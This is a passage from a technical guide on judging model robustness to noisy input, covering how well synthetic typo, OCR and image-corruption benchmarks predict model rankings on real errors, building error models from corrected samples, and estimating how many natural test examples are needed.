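The gain also depends on how many errors the input contains. In German, the noise-trained model leads by 10.9 points when 39% of words are misspelled, by 3.4 at 10% and by 0.2 at 2.4%. On clean text it trails by 0.7. The two models therefore tie at an error rate of roughly 2%, so noise training would not help a team whose users make fewer mistakes than that, even if a test with an error in every third word showed a large gain.

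Karpukhin and colleagues also tested on Reddit posts without adding any noise. Noise training raised the score from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and lowered it from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French. They call this result preliminary. A plausible explanation is that the posts contain few misspellings but many new words, emoticons and abbreviations, such as "catho" for "catholique", and training on random typos doesn't prepare a model for those.

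### Search queries with generated and real typos

Researchers have compared noise-trained search models on both generated typos and typos people made while searching. The models are dense retrievers, which match queries to passages by meaning. Many use BERT, which splits words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. BERT keeps "information" as one piece but splits "infromation" into four, so one typo changes much of the model's input.

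In *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) trained retrievers on queries with generated typos. Later methods often use the same five kinds of typo in training and in the main test: a letter inserted, deleted or replaced at random, a letter replaced by its keyboard neighbour, and two adjacent letters swapped. The test usually adds these typos to 6,980 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of Bing searches and 8.8 million passages.

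*CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* (Zhuang and Zuccon, 2022) introduced DL-Typo, a natural-noise test set of 60 misspelled queries from AOL search logs, with corrections by human annotators. People made these errors while searching, so the errors are more natural than those in retyped questions. But Zhuang and Zuccon chose equal numbers of insertions, deletions, transpositions and replacements, the same types that their generator produces. Some agreement between DL-Typo and the synthetic test is therefore expected from this selection alone, and DL-Typo can't show how the retrievers handle other types of errors.

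Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, ran five training methods on both tests. They used BERT and also CharacterBERT, a version that reads each word letter by letter. The methods are:

- training on clean queries only
- adding queries with generated typos
- adding typos and also pulling the model's representation of a misspelled query towards that of the correct one (contrastive training)
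- self-teaching, which trains the model to score passages for a misspelled query as it does for the correct query
- dual self-teaching, which does the same in both directions, from queries to passages and from passages to queries, with 40 misspelled versions of each query

Scores in the table are multiplied by 100. The score for generated typos is MRR@10, which depends on how high the first relevant passage ranks, and the score for real typos is nDCG@10, which accounts for the relevance of all top ten passages. Because the metrics differ, only the order within each column can be compared.

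| Training | BERT, generated | BERT, real | CharacterBERT, generated | CharacterBERT, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean queries only | 14.3 | 27.6 | 16.2 | 26.8 |
| Typos added | 22.7 | 39.8 | 25.8 | 41.4 |
| Contrastive | 23.4 | 38.7 | 26.3 | 46.6 |
| Self-teaching | 23.7 | 39.2 | 27.4 | 46.9 |
| Dual self-teaching | 26.0 | 43.2 | 28.8 | 52.9 |

Kendall's tau between the model rankings on generated and real typos is 0.6 for the BERT models, 1 for the CharacterBERT models and 0.87 for all ten together. The ranking on clean MS MARCO queries, where all ten models score between 32.1 and 33.6, would have been a poor substitute. Its tau with the ranking on real typos is only 0.13.

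*Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2024) compared seven BERT retrievers on the same two tests. No two retrievers swapped order between the tests, though one pair tied on generated typos.

The position of the typos seems to affect retrievers' scores more than their order. In *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022) used the same software library to make the training and test typos. When they moved the test typos from random words to words that the query shares with the correct passage, typically names, the MS MARCO scores of four retrievers fell by 5 to 7 points, but their order stayed the same.

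### What 60 queries can settle

In the experiment by Tasawong and colleagues, the retrievers in each of the three reversed pairs score within 1.1 points of each other on real typos, and 60 queries are too few to tell which is better. If the difference between two retrievers varies from query to query with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for their average difference extends about 5 points on either side, and detecting a one-point lead would take about 1,500 queries. Even dual self-teaching's 3.4-point lead over the next-best BERT model was not statistically significant, though its 6-point lead among the CharacterBERT models was.

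Retraining can also change the results on DL-Typo. Tasawong et al. and Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas each trained BERT with dual self-teaching. Their versions scored 26.0 and 25.9 on generated typos, but 43.2 and 41.2 on the real typos in DL-Typo.

The relevance ratings may also put some methods at a disadvantage. Annotators rated only passages that one of seven earlier systems had placed in its top ten. Contrastive training and dual self-teaching weren't among those systems, so some of the good passages they find may have no rating and count as irrelevant. This could be why contrastive training ranks below plain typo training for BERT on real queries.

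The agreement for clearly separated models is more convincing. Of the 45 pairs in the table, 31 are more than 5 points apart on real typos, and the generated typos order all 31 correctly. But 16 of those 31 pairs compare a model that never saw typos in training with one that did. These 16 pairs show that typo training helps on real errors of these types, so gₙ is well above zero, but not that it helps as much as the generated test suggests.

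Each method's gain can be measured as the share of the lost score it recovers. BERT scores 33.1 on clean MS MARCO queries and 14.3 on queries with generated typos. Adding typos to the training data raises the typo score to 22.7, which recovers 45% of the loss. On DL-Typo, which has real typos, the same training recovers 30%. The recovered share is smaller on real typos for all four methods and both networks, although the two tests use different metrics. With a reciprocal-rank metric on both, the share is smaller on real typos in seven of the eight cases.

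A difference of that size could change a close ranking. In results from Zhuang and Zuccon, TCT-ColBERTv2, a stronger retriever without typo training, scores 35.8 on clean MS MARCO queries, and a typo-trained BERT scores 32.5. On generated typos, the BERT model leads by 21.5 to 19.9. Typo training had raised its score there by 7.9 points, from 13.6. If only two thirds of that gain carried over to real typos, as the repaired shares of 45% and 30% suggest, the BERT model would score 18.9, below TCT-ColBERTv2's 19.9.

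### Training pictures that resemble the test

Developers of image models often add altered pictures to the training data, a practice called augmentation. In 2026, *Suppress and Diversify* still described it as a dominant way to protect models against corruptions. Researchers usually leave the test's own corruptions out of the training, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this isn't enough to keep the test's noise new to the model. In one experiment, models trained on pictures made by overlaying shifted copies of an image did much better on motion blur. The training included no blur, but the overlaid copies look blurred.

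Mintun and colleagues measured such resemblance with a trained network. For an alteration t, let f(t) be the average change that it causes in the network's last hidden layer. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption c is then

d = minₐ ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖

where a runs over many sampled augmentations and f̄(c) is the average for the corruption. The formula uses the closest sample because a few similar training pictures can be enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of pixel noise and motion blur, the error on pixel noise stayed low until the noisy share was close to zero. They then tested 512 combinations of augmentations on small pictures. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6.

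To find out how much of the progress on ImageNet-C depended on resemblance between training and test corruptions, they wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They chose the severities so that a model with ordinary training would have about the same error rate on both sets. The next table gives error rates in percent for some of their models.

| Model | Relies on special augmentation | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
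|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | No | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| ResNet-50, AutoAugment | Yes | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | Yes | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | Yes | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | Yes | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | No | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| Small vision transformer | No | 44.5 | 41.1 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds pixel noise to square patches of the training images, lowers the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new corruptions. It nearly ties with AugMix on ImageNet-C but trails it by 4.2 points on the new corruptions. Across the ordinary model and all seven augmentation methods in the study, tau between the two tests is 0.71.

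The reversals are larger between models that rely on augmentation and models that don't. Patch Gaussian beats EfficientNet-B0 by 6.4 points on ImageNet-C and loses to it by 3.2 on the new corruptions. Of the study's 35 such pairs, 9 change order. In all 9, the model that relies on augmentation ranks higher on ImageNet-C and lower on the new corruptions, as one would expect if gₛ is larger than gₙ.

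Both test sets are synthetic, so these results can't show how the models would rank on real fog or blur. The broader methods keep part of their advantage, since AugMix still lowers the error by 5.3 points on the new corruptions. Mintun and colleagues expect synthetic results to hold for real corruptions that look similar.

### Language models with unknown training noise

It is harder to tell which current language models have trained on noise, because web text contains misspellings and a model may have learned from them even if its developers added none. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found the mT5 models most robust to Wikipedia misspellings and think their massive training data is the likely reason. Zhao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improves a model's answers to clean questions but may make it more vulnerable to typos. Two versions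 of the same model could therefore differ in how much performance they lose to noise if their later training differed.

Neither study trains a model on one generator's typos and compares its gain on those typos with its gain on human typos, so neither estimates gₛ and gₙ for language models. The experiment would take little compute with a small open model. A team could train one copy on MulTypo errors and another on clean text, then test both on new MulTypo errors and on the retyped questions from *NoiseQA*.

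### Checking for overlap between training and test noise

Before comparing models, a team can ask each model's developers which kinds of errors they added in training, how often, and with which software. An assurance that the model was not trained with the test's own noise generator is not enough, as the shifted pictures and the motion blur show. Noise training is no reason to exclude a model, because it may help users too, but the team needs to know which scores to distrust.

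If the developers don't say what noise their models trained on, the team can test the candidates with a second, private noise generator. It should set the severity so that a model without noise training scores about the same with both generators, as Mintun and colleagues did. A candidate that does much worse with the private generator may have trained on noise like the public one's. A lower score isn't proof, because a method that trains on pictures with altered textures also did worse on Mintun and colleagues' new corruptions, although its pictures look unlike any corruption in ImageNet-C.

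Belinkov and Bisk's results show that the private generator has to produce noise unlike any the model trained on. Their model trained on wrong keys leads the clean-trained model by 26.9 points on wrong keys but by only 0.9 on swapped letters, so a private test with swapped letters would have shown that the advantage was false without using any human misspellings. The same test would not have caught the problem in the model trained on scrambled words and wrong keys, which leads by 22.3 points on swapped letters, because scrambling includes swaps, but by only 1.6 on human misspellings.

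The private test should therefore contain types of error missing from the candidates' training, such as deletions for a model that has seen only swaps and wrong keys. Mintun and colleagues make a similar recommendation for images. Because ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption, they recommend that developers who tune their augmentations on some types test on others that look different. The extra corruptions that ImageNet-C provides for tuning are too similar to the test corruptions for this purpose.

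Testing with a private noise generator can show that a model's advantage is false, but it may miss a real advantage. The translation model trained on human misspellings scores below the clean-trained model on swapped letters and wrong keys, so a team with only those two tests would have rejected it.

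## When and how to simulate one's own error sources

A private noise generator is less likely to miss a real advantage if it reproduces the errors that the product's users and software make. Building such a generator requires a team to collect real inputs, work out what people meant to enter and measure how the two differ, so it is worthwhile only in some cases.

### When a general benchmark is not enough

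Some errors come from a particular program. In *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021) turned the sentences of two English test sets into images and used Tesseract, a free optical character recognition program, to read them back into text. On one set, Tesseract 3 got 22.7% of the words wrong, while Tesseract 4 got 3.5% wrong on images with pixel noise and 14.9% on warped images. A benchmark made with one version may be far too hard or too easy for a product that uses another.

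The Tesseract version can also change which model is better. Namysl and colleagues trained copies of a model that labels each word's part of speech, using two imitations of Tesseract 4's errors, one from a table of letter confusions and one from a neural network that rewrites whole sentences with errors. On warped and noisy images read by Tesseract 4, the copy trained with the neural network led 93.4% to 92.1%. On text from Tesseract 3, the copy trained with the table led 91.4% to 90.9%. The same reversal occurred on the other test set and with another training method, so it is unlikely to be chance. The neural network's advantage was apparently specific to the version it had learned from.

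Users differ as much as programs do in the errors they make. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) compared texts that annotators had corrected. About 6% of the words were wrong in essays by Czech schoolchildren, 16% in Czech web discussions and 22% in essays by people learning Czech. A benchmark with a single error rate can match at most one of these groups.

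Typing errors differ between scripts. Chinese and Japanese typists usually type in Roman letters and then pick the characters from a list. *READIN* (Si, Zhang et al., 2023) examined 240 retyped Chinese inputs and traced 56% of the errors to picking the wrong word from the list. A generator that replaces letters with their keyboard neighbours cannot imitate that step.

A ranking is also not enough when the team needs a score or a cut-off. In one test by Si and colleagues, a model has to decide whether two questions from financial customer service mean the same thing. After people retyped the questions, a Chinese version of RoBERTa recognized 42.8% of the matching pairs, down from 78.9%. On pairs with different meanings, its accuracy rose from 65.8% to 81.9%. The model relies on shared words to detect shared meaning, and typing errors leave the questions with fewer words in common. A company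 that chose its cut-off on clean text would miss most repeated questions, even if it had picked the best model.

The earlier experiments showed that general benchmarks are also unreliable for comparing models that have similar scores or that trained on similar noise. Simulating one's own error sources reduces both problems, but only tests on natural inputs can determine the ranking conclusively.

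A simulation can sometimes be simple. Náplava and colleagues tested models for several tasks, including translation and finding names, on text with errors in the proportions typical of different groups of writers. Performance fell roughly in line with the share of wrong words for every group, and they conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the types. A team with a typo script should therefore start by matching the script's error rate to that of its users. But the experiment mostly used one basic model per task, so it can't show which of two models would lose less performance. The type of error also mattered in some cases, as wrong capitals particularly hurt the name-finding model and stripping all accents from Czech text lowered translation scores by about 10 BLEU points.

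### Collecting and correcting real inputs

The team with the help page has no customer messages with correct answers, but it doesn't need answers to build a noise generator. It needs a random sample of real messages and, for each one, the text the customer meant to write. It should also record each message's device and language, because the errors will change if customers move from computers to phones.

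The team should set aside part of the sample before looking at any errors. Once it has tuned the generator on a message, it can no longer use that message to test how well the generator works on new ones. Náplava and colleagues similarly estimate the errors for training and for testing from different texts.

Annotators can then rewrite each message as the customer probably meant it. If two annotators correct the same messages, their disagreements show how often the meaning is unclear. For scans and recordings, the original page or audio usually shows what the correct text is. Large archives offer a shortcut because they often contain several copies of the same passage. *Leveraging Text Repetitions and Denoising Autoencoders in OCR Post-correction* (2019) compares such copies to reconstruct the likely original, then counts each copy's differences from it. OCR correction programs worked better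 when trained on noise with these measured frequencies than on uniform noise.

The next step is to sort the errors by type. Náplava and colleagues use eight types: accents, capitals, spelling, word beginnings and endings, punctuation, spaces, word order, and common phrases that writers get wrong. They estimate how often each type occurs in a group's texts and call these probabilities the group's profile. Sorting also reveals errors that a simple script would never produce. For example, a phone's autocorrect can turn a mistyped word into a different, correctly spelled one.

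A few hundred errors are enough to estimate roughly how common each type is. If a type makes up 30% of 400 errors, its true share is probably between 26% and 34%. With only 40 errors, as in the German translation experiment, the range is far wider. If customers write 12 words per message and get 8% of them wrong, the team needs about 420 messages to find 400 errors.

### Turning the counts into an error model

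For errors in single characters, the error model can be a table of probabilities. Write N(c, h) for the number of times the intended character c appears in context h, such as after a particular letter, and N(c, h → o) for the number of times the output there is o. Then

P(o | c, h) = N(c, h → o) / N(c, h)

A program gets the counts by lining up each noisy text with its corrected version using the fewest possible insertions, deletions and replacements. *NAT* (2020) adds a symbol for "nothing" to the table, so a missing letter counts as a change into nothing and an extra letter as a change from nothing.

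The following row is invented. It covers 2,000 places where a scanned page has the letter "l".

| Output | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| l | 1,940 | 97.0% |
| 1 | 32 | 1.6% |
| i | 16 | 0.8% |
| Nothing | 8 | 0.4% |
| t | 4 | 0.2% |

To add noise to clean text, the program makes a separate random choice for every "l". It has a 97% chance of keeping the letter, a 1.6% chance of writing "1", a 0.8% chance of writing "i", a 0.4% chance of dropping the letter and a 0.2% chance of writing "t".

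This row doesn't account for context. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 letters stand next to another "l", as in "bill", and that 20 of these came out as "1", compared with only 12 of the other 1,700. The probability of this error is then 6.7% next to another "l" and 0.7% elsewhere. A generator that used 1.6% everywhere would make about 5 of these errors in the double letters instead of 20, and 27 elsewhere instead of 12. If customers often ask about their bills, it would put too few errors in the word that matters most in their questions.

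Using more context leaves fewer examples per row, and the rates of rare errors are already uncertain. With four cases of "t", the true rate could be from 0.05% to 0.5%. An error that never occurred in 2,000 places could still have a rate of up to about 0.15%. A team with little data should use context only where it makes a large difference.

A character table covers many OCR errors but not all. According to *Advancing Post-OCR Correction* (2024), when OCR software misread a single character in two large collections, it produced one wrong character in 87.9% of cases and several characters in the rest. A separate kind of error turns two characters into one, such as reading "rn" as "m", and a table of single characters can't reproduce it properly. Teams with no corrected scans can start with the paper's method of comparing pictures of letters in several fonts to find pairs that look alike, since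 OCR software often confuses these.

Errors also cluster. Namysl and colleagues point out that OCR software reads some passages perfectly and others hardly at all, whereas their error tables gave most sentences a similar error rate. Suppose the software gets 3% of characters wrong. If the errors are independent, 84% of 60-character lines contain at least one. If instead half the pages are perfect and the other half have 6% of characters wrong, only 49% of lines contain an error, but those lines have more errors on average. This clustering would favor a model that copes well with badly damaged text. To imitate it, the generator can draw an error rate for each sentence before drawing the errors, as Náplava and colleagues do.

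More complex generators can learn some of these patterns. *Scrambled text* (2024) imitates OCR errors with a Markov process, a random process in which each step depends on the one before. The sentence-rewriting network of Namysl and colleagues generates each character based on the whole correct sentence and its own preceding output. The variation in its error rates between sentences was much closer to that of real OCR output. But Namysl and colleagues generated 10 million sentence pairs for this approach, far more than any team could correct by hand.

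They could do that because OCR errors come from software, which can produce as many as anyone wants. A program rendered the sentences in 90 fonts and distorted the images, and Tesseract read them. A team that runs its own OCR software or speech recognizer can make its test set the same way, without fitting an error model. The difficult part is making the input realistic. *Augraphy* (2022) adds simulated damage to document images. On 15 documents, the damage lowered Tesseract's word accuracy by 52% on average and by up to 84%. A team would have to reduce the damage until its software makes about as many errors as it does on real scans. For speech, a team can create the input with cloned voices and a simulated recording channel.

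### How many natural examples the check needs

Finally, the team adds correct answers to the messages it put aside, runs the candidate models on both the simulated and the natural set, and compares the two rankings. The natural set has to be large enough to show which of two models is better.

Let g be the true gap between two models and d the share of inputs on which exactly one of them is right. With n inputs, the measured gap has a standard error of about √(d/n). A gap counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the measured gap to pass that mark in 80% of samples, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Therefore

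n ≈ 2.8² · d / g²

If exactly one of the two models is correct on 10% of inputs and their true accuracy gap is 2 points, the check needs 7.84 · 0.10 / 0.02², or about 1,960 inputs. The table gives the number for other cases.

| True gap | Disagreement on 5% | Disagreement on 10% | Disagreement on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,680 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 440 | 870 | 1,740 |
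| 5 points | 160 | 310 | 630 |

The 3,920 questions for a one-point gap are about twice the 1,900 given earlier for the same case. With 1,900 questions, the interval excludes zero only if the measured lead is at least one point, and half of all samples will give a smaller lead.

To measure the gap in accuracy between two models, the team only has to label the inputs on which their answers differ, because the others can't affect the gap. Of 1,960 messages, these are the roughly 200 that exactly one model gets right, plus those that both get wrong in different ways. Labeling only these messages doesn't show how accurate either model is.

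Testing only messages that contain errors can also save work. Ravichander and colleagues found that 51.6% of their retyped questions differed from the original. At that rate, a model that leads by 4 points on messages with errors and ties on the others leads by about 2 points overall. At 10% disagreement between the models, detecting the lead takes 1,960 random messages but only about 490 with errors. The team then has to combine the result with the scores on clean messages, weighting each group by its natural share.

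If the check finds a clear reversal, the scores for each type of error may show what the simulation gets wrong. After changing the generator, the team needs new natural messages for the next check.

If the natural set is large enough to separate the two best models, the team can choose between them without the simulation. The simulation is therefore most useful for later decisions. A team that compares new models every few months can check its generator once and reuse it until its users or its software change.

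### Ways of obtaining realistic errors

A team can have people re-enter the inputs of an existing test set instead of simulating errors. Si and colleagues did this for four Chinese test sets with about 10,500 inputs in total. Three people retyped each input, each using a different input program. They had to type about 40 characters a minute and could not correct their mistakes. Ten speakers aged 32 to 64, from different parts of China, also read the inputs aloud, with three speakers per input. They recorded themselves on their phones amid ordinary background noise, and a commercial recognizer transcribed the recordings.

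The whole project cost about 30,000 yuan, or less than half a yuan per re-entered input. Re-entry is cheap because the test sets already come with correct answers. The rules given to typists affect the error rate. Some typists in the trial runs tended to check and fix their text, and Si and colleagues stopped them to make the test harder. Between 17% and 19% of the characters in the typed versions were wrong, which is probably more than users would leave in. A team that wants to match its users' error rate should let typists make corrections.

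Re-entering inputs by keyboard does not replace re-entering them by voice. On the matching question pairs, the model MacBERT beat the Chinese RoBERTa by 5.6 points on typed input but trailed it by 1.1 points on spoken input. The 1.1-point deficit may be due to chance, but MacBERT's clear lead on typed questions did not carry over to speech.

People can also write each kind of variation on request. Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, did this at Amazon for assistants that must recognize what a user wants. They chose seven types of variation common in messages to such assistants. Some, such as synonyms, are not errors, but the assistant still has to understand them. Trained staff wrote most of the variants, while programs changed the capitalization and inserted human misspellings from a public list. The next table shows how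 often three versions of BERT recognized the purpose of requests about flights.

| Variation | Requests | Plain BERT | Trained on capitals | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 893 | 72.2 | 98.2 | 70.8 |
| Misspellings | 893 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 97.1 |
| Abbreviations | 99 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| Other word forms | 115 | 97.4 | 95.4 | 96.5 |
| Paraphrases | 217 | 77.8 | 83.6 | 91.4 |
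| Punctuation | 243 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Synonyms | 225 | 76.8 | 82.3 | 91.8 |

A typo benchmark would be nearly useless for choosing among these three models, because they score almost the same on misspellings. The choice depends on how often customers write in capitals. The model trained on capitals leads by 1.3 points on average if all seven types are equally common, but the model trained on paraphrases leads by 3 points if nobody writes in capitals. The two models tie when about 10% of the varied requests are in capitals and the other six types are equally common. The suite doesn't show what share of customers' varied requests are in capitals, so a team has to count this in its own messages.

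The staff-written sets are also small. At 10% disagreement, 99 requests can reliably show a gap of about 9 points, and 243 requests a gap of about 6. Results for the same noise type can also change between experiments. *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise* (Krone, Sengupta and Mansour, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reported that plain BERT scored 57.6% on synonyms and 90.9% on paraphrases, with test sets of the same size. Retraining the model or editing the requests could explain the difference.

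The staff reworded each request but didn't change details such as cities and dates, so their sets can't show what happens when a customer abbreviates the destination.

MulTypo, the keyboard-based generator, needs no new human input because Zhao and colleagues took its settings from earlier research on typing. Extra letters make up about 15% of its typos, and wrong, missing and transposed letters about 28% each. It never changes the first letter of a word, and it replaces a letter only with a neighbour in the same row. These settings describe physical keyboards, and Zhao and colleagues note that touchscreens produce different errors, which automatic correction changes further. For customers who type on phones, the help page team should replace the settings with its own error counts and add the wrong words that automatic correction inserts.

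### Why natural-looking errors can still give the wrong ranking

Researchers often support a noise method by asking people whether its errors look real. Si and colleagues showed two judges 160 pairs of sentences for each input method. One sentence in each pair contained errors from re-entry, and in the other a program had replaced characters with others that sound the same. The judges found the re-entered sentence more plausible in 87.5% of the keyboard pairs and 86.3% of the speech pairs.

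Such ratings can expose faults in a generator. For example, the program that replaced characters often changed only one character in a two-character word, whereas typists tend to get the whole word wrong. But judges see one sentence at a time, so they can't tell whether a test set contains the right proportions of each error. In the earlier example of key swaps and phonetic misspellings, a test set of only key swaps could get a perfect rating for every sentence and still rank the wrong model first.

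The ratings also depend on who the judges are and what the generator is compared with. Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo only with a cruder generator, not with real typos. Nine of the 15 people who judged the Georgian sentences had only a basic knowledge of the language. People also found sentences with more typos less natural, whichever generator had made them, so a generator can improve its rating by making fewer errors than real users do.

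An error can also look wrong to people and still affect models in the right way, as synthetic snow did with the street-scene models.

Si and colleagues could have measured ranking agreement directly, because they had a program that generates synthetic errors for the same sentences, but they used its output only for plausibility ratings and training. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 models on MulTypo but only one on the Wikipedia misspellings. A team that uses MulTypo or a similar generator therefore still has to check whether model rankings on the synthetic errors match those on natural errors.

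### Choosing between a benchmark, a simulation and natural data

The right choice depends mainly on how close the candidate models are in performance, where the errors come from, and whether the team needs more than a ranking.

| Situation | What to use | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The candidates are far apart on clean inputs | General benchmark | An error rate close to the users' |
| The errors come from software that the team runs | Simulation that sends clean material through that software | Enough real scans or recordings to match the error rate |
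| No benchmark covers the users' language, script or device | Simulation based on corrected messages | About 400 errors, and separate messages for the check |
| The team will compare new models regularly | Simulation, checked once on natural inputs | A new check when the users or the software change |
| Some candidates may have trained on the benchmark's noise | Simulation with errors missing from their training, then natural data | Information about their training, or a withheld generator |
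| The two best candidates are about 2 points apart | Natural data | About 2,000 inputs if they disagree on 10% |
| The product has to reach a certain score | Natural data | About 680 labelled inputs to measure an accuracy of 80% to within 3 points |
| The team cannot get any real inputs | Several general benchmarks with different kinds of noise | Treating the order of close candidates as unknown |
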